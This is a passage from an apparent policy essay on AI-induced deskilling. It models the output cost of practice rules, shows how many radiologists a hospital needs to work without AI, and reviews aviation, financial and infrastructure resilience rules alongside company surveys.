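How much output falls when people must practise without AI depends heavily on how the rule defines practice. Suppose a rule requires people to do one task in five by hand. If a task takes an hour by hand and half an hour with AI, five tasks take three hours under the rule instead of two and a half, so output per hour falls by 17%. If AI is ten times as fast as working by hand, five tasks take 1.4 hours instead of 0.5, and output per hour falls by 64%.

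Now suppose the rule instead reserves one eight-hour day of a 40-hour week for work without AI. If AI doubles people's speed, they would finish 72 tasks a week instead of 80, a loss of 10%. If AI makes them ten times as fast, they would finish 328 tasks instead of 400, a loss of 18%.

In general, if AI makes people *s* times as fast and the rule covers a share *q*, the fraction of output lost is:

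- 1 − 1/(1 + *q*(*s* − 1)), if *q* is a share of tasks
- *q*(1 − 1/*s*), if *q* is a share of working hours

| How much faster people work with AI | Output lost if 20% of tasks are by hand | Hours this takes | Output lost if 20% of hours are by hand | Tasks this covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 17% | 33% | 10% | 11% |
| 5 times | 44% | 56% | 16% | 5% |
| 10 times | 64% | 71% | 18% | 2% |

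Reserving 20% of working hours for work without AI reduces output by at most 20% compared with using AI all the time. If 20% of tasks are reserved instead, the loss grows as AI gets faster and approaches 100%. Korean researchers who simulated a 20% practice rule for tasks described it as one day in a five-day week, but a fifth of the tasks takes a fifth of the week only if AI saves no time. If AI is ten times as fast, doing those tasks by hand takes more than three and a half days a week.

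Reserving hours for work without AI looks like the better option. A radiologist who reads 50 scans unaided every Friday gets the same practice however many the AI helps with on other days. But this assumes that skill depends on how much people practise, not on the share of their work they do themselves, and nobody has established that. Someone who handles 98% of cases with AI may get into the habit of waiting for its answer.

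Faster AI also gives employers more reason to drop the rule. For someone who completes eight tasks a day by hand, working without AI one day a week means giving up eight tasks when AI doubles their speed and 72 when it makes them ten times as fast. A firm that quietly abandoned the practice day would raise its output by 11% in the first case and 22% in the second. If the rule instead required a fifth of all tasks to be done by hand, abandoning it would raise output by 20% and 180%, and few firms would comply for long without inspections. But a firm that keeps its practice day still produces over four times as much with the faster AI as with the slower one, so it can more easily absorb the loss.

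A lighter schedule would reduce output less. The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026) reports that David Martin of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) suggests people take a week off from AI every quarter. One week in 13 without AI would cut output by about 4% if AI doubles people's speed and 7% if it makes them ten times as fast. This schedule may not be enough to maintain their skills, because the pilots in the 1971 study had forgotten many of their procedures after four months without flying, and people would still go about three months between practice weeks.

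### Eight radiologists

Practice is not enough if there are too few people to do the work. The four radiologists in the invented hospital each read 250 scans a day with AI, or 1,000 between them. Suppose practising one day a week restores their unaided speed from 40 scans a day to 50. The hospital then needs a fifth radiologist to keep up its output, and if the AI disappears, the five can read only 250 of the 400 urgent scans each day.

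The hospital needs eight radiologists to read all 400. Reading 1,000 scans with AI takes only half their time, so they have time to read 250 by hand every day for practice and the other 750 with AI. The main expense is therefore the four extra salaries, and the practice adds almost nothing.

The hospital could also pay reservists, such as recent retirees, to come in one day a week. Five full-time radiologists and three reservists could read the 400 urgent scans, which would cost 1.6 extra salaries instead of four. The reservists would have to be able to start within hours, and they could not also be reservists for neighbouring hospitals.

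### Switching the AI off on purpose

Kaminov proposes that hospitals, utilities, financial institutions, governments and large technology companies should periodically work without their strongest AI to find out where losing AI would be dangerous or impossible to reverse. They would not be expected to keep up normal output.

A hospital can test its backup supplier by switching off its main AI model, then test its ability to work without AI by switching off both models on another occasion.

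The exercise causes the least disruption at the hospitals that need it least. After a week without AI, the department with eight radiologists would have 4,200 non-urgent scans waiting. Once the AI was back, the department could read 2,000 scans a day, twice as many as arrive, and would clear the backlog in under five days. The department with four radiologists would leave 240 urgent scans unread on the first day. Even with the AI back, it would have no spare capacity, so it could not clear its backlog without help.

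A hospital that suspects it is in the second position should begin by having staff read old scans without AI, using scans whose correct readings it knows. This would show whether they are too slow or make too many mistakes, without delaying any patient's care. The hospital could then try a single shift without AI, with borrowed radiologists standing by. Many hospitals already keep paper forms for days when their electronic records fail, and could add the loss of AI to their drills for those failures.

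### Rules for pilots, banks and power stations

Aviation has gone furthest in testing what people can do unaided. The eCFR's *Pilots* requires American airline pilots to fly a departure and an arrival by hand in an advanced simulator at least every 24 months. They must also practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, a failure that nearly all the 747 pilots in the NASA simulator had trouble with. The government introduced this training in the Federal Register's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013).

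*Flightpath Management* (2022), further non-binding advice from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, at least occasionally for the whole departure and arrival. The FAA also wants airlines to test pilots with surprises, because a pilot can become good at the standard exercises without being good at much else. In one suggested test, the pilot flies an approach by hand from 20 miles out, with no automatic throttle, no steering guidance on the display and no directions from air traffic control.

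The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Requiring professionals to work without AI for 20% of their hours would be such a quota, and the evidence for it is one simulation with invented rates of learning and forgetting.

Under the aviation rules, pilots are tested individually on their own ability. This is enough for an airline because every flight still carries at least two pilots, but individual tests would not show whether a hospital that had cut its staff still had enough people to work without AI.

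The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act mainly tests whether financial firms can recover from technical failures. Firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest must practise switching from their main computer systems to backups. If an outside supplier supports an important function, they also need a tested plan for moving the work to another supplier or doing it in-house. The Act required the authorities drafting its detailed rules to consider a supplier's insolvency and, where relevant, political risks in its home country, such as the sort of order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026. But the articles on continuity and testing do not require firms to check whether staff could do the work unaided, so a bank might pass even if nobody there could still assess a loan.

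British rules could test either a firm's ability to work without AI or its ability to switch suppliers. Firms must test whether they could stay within their impact tolerances, the limits on disruption that the Financial Conduct Authority's *Operational Resilience Instrument 2021* (2021) defines at least partly as lengths of time. Under the FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, they should consider scenarios in which they lose key people, a supplier or the technology behind the service, but the rules do not specify who or what has to restore it. Firms choose the scenarios themselves. Losing all AI would test how well people and simpler tools can run the service, while losing one supplier is easier to pass and may measure only how fast the firm can switch to another.

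The House of Commons Treasury Committee wants stress tests designed for AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) says the committee noted in January 2026 that neither the Bank of England nor the FCA ran cyber or market stress tests specific to AI. The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden (2026), replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. These scenarios may not cover the loss of AI. The committee wanted firms to be ready for market shocks caused by AI, and two scenarios that an industry taskforce has already published concern attackers who use AI. A bank could prepare for such shocks and attacks and still not know what it would do if it lost its own AI.

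In December 2025 America's cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which contains detailed advice for power stations, waterworks and other infrastructure. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend that any process using AI should be able to revert to manual control or older automation, and that operators decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. They also suggest training staff to check AI's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. The document is guidance, and it sets no regular test of whether a plant's staff could run it without AI.

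### What companies are trying

Few companies seem to have done much on their own initiative. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports a BCG survey of 70 senior executives. Half said they already saw deskilling in their organisations. Only one company in ten had a strategy or a targeted programme to deal with it, and a third had never explicitly discussed it.

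BCG's sample was only 70 executives, so even if it had picked them at random, the true share who see deskilling could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower. The executives were also only giving their impressions, and nobody tested their staff. BCG sells advice on managing a workforce, so it benefits if companies believe they have a serious problem and no plan.

Larger surveys share the last two weaknesses. In *AI training may be weakening workers' human skills*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that General Assembly, a training company, surveyed 510 leaders in human resources and staff training, and 52% thought AI was degrading skills such as communication and collaboration. IBM (2026), which sells AI and consulting, found that 60% of employees worried about losing skills. The survey findings also differ on which skills are at risk, since BCG's executives thought empathy, active listening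 and leadership were relatively safe.

Goel and colleagues give examples of companies that set aside time to work without AI. An Indian bank holds a session without AI on the first Friday of each month, with case studies, design assignments and briefings. A telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day contest to build prototypes without AI. These exercises may keep people thinking, but someone who does well at a design assignment may still be unable to process a day's payments by hand.

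Shell's approach is closer to what an essential service needs. Its junior staff must frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis before they use AI to improve it. This makes practice part of ordinary work, so managers are less likely to cancel it than a special session. BCG reports faster progress towards independent work but gives no figures. Other companies have built AI tools that point to where judgement is needed without supplying the answer, like the guided tutor in the Turkish schools. Some also run drills in which the AI gives deliberately wrong answers to see whether staff notice. Those drills could help staff deal with a faulty model, but they do not show whether staff could work without AI.

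### Four salaries for 144 scans

A hospital administrator might object that practising without AI harms patients to prepare for an emergency that might never come. If AI reads scans better than doctors do, doctors are more likely to misread the scans they practise on without it. Suppose unaided doctors misread 5% of scans and doctors with AI misread 2%. Reading 250 scans a day without AI would then cause seven or eight extra mistakes.

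The hospital can avoid most of this harm by having the AI check each scan after the doctor has recorded an opinion. The patient benefits from both readings, and the doctor finds out about mistakes at once, which should help them learn. Doctors might become careless if they know the AI will catch their errors, so the hospital should track how often their first readings are right.

The objection about money is harder to answer. If the hospital with four radiologists lost its AI for 30 days, it would leave 7,200 urgent scans unread. If that happened once in 50 years, hiring four more radiologists would prevent an average of 144 unread urgent scans a year, or 36 per new radiologist, which each could read by hand in less than a day. A hospital could almost certainly help more patients by spending those salaries on something else. If the hospital lost its AI like this once in five years, the average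 would be 1,440 a year, and the decision would be much closer. Nobody knows how often such a loss would happen, and keeping a good open-weight model in reserve would make it less frequent.

This calculation leaves out the work the extra radiologists could do in ordinary years, such as teaching, seeing patients or giving second opinions on difficult scans. They would also let the hospital switch off a faulty AI system before a repair was ready. The average also understates the harm if every hospital lost its AI at once, because patients could not go elsewhere.

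The hospital can also cut the cost by protecting only its minimum service, as Kaminov's test allows. Reading all 1,000 scans without AI would take 20 radiologists, but reading the 400 urgent ones takes eight. This works only if the reduced service is good enough to be worth running. The FCA tells financial firms that resuming a degraded service is usually appropriate only when its benefits outweigh the harm of staying closed until everything is repaired. Similarly, an exhausted radiologist who misreads a scan may do more harm than one who sends the patient to another hospital.

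### Choosing which functions to protect

A regulator cannot require spare staff for everything AI does. To apply the working criterion, with its minimum level of service (M) and maximum tolerable time (T), it would first need a list of services that might qualify. The FCA's factors for choosing important services are a sensible start. They include how many customers there are, how vulnerable they are, how urgently they need the service and whether they could get it elsewhere. Kaminov also proposes that critical sectors report which functions they can no longer perform without AI. Such reports would be useful but incomplete, because organisations can lose an ability without knowing it. The accounting firm, for example, did not know until clients complained.

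The regulator should set M and T before anyone measures fallback capacity (F), or organisations will be tempted to set a minimum they can already meet. M should include a limit on errors and reflect the busiest periods, as the FCA advises for impact tolerances. The regulator should then measure F with every AI model switched off and total it across a region, because checking each hospital's plan separately could miss that five hospitals all plan to borrow the same six radiologists.

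T largely determines which remedy works. If people can wait only hours, as with urgent scans, the hospital needs practised staff on duty or on call. If they can wait weeks, as they might for a planning permit, a list of former staff and a tested manual may be enough. If they can wait years, the regulator can rely on records, a few training posts and perhaps a pilot plant. Functions with a short T and a large gap between F and M should come first. This is especially true where the organisation is still cutting staff, because training a new radiologist takes much longer than keeping an existing one.

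Some functions that fail the test will still not be worth protecting in this way. For example, hiring a radiologist would be extravagant for the remote clinic that never had one and has only 20 urgent scans a day. A regulator could reasonably ask the clinic only to keep a spare model on its own computer.
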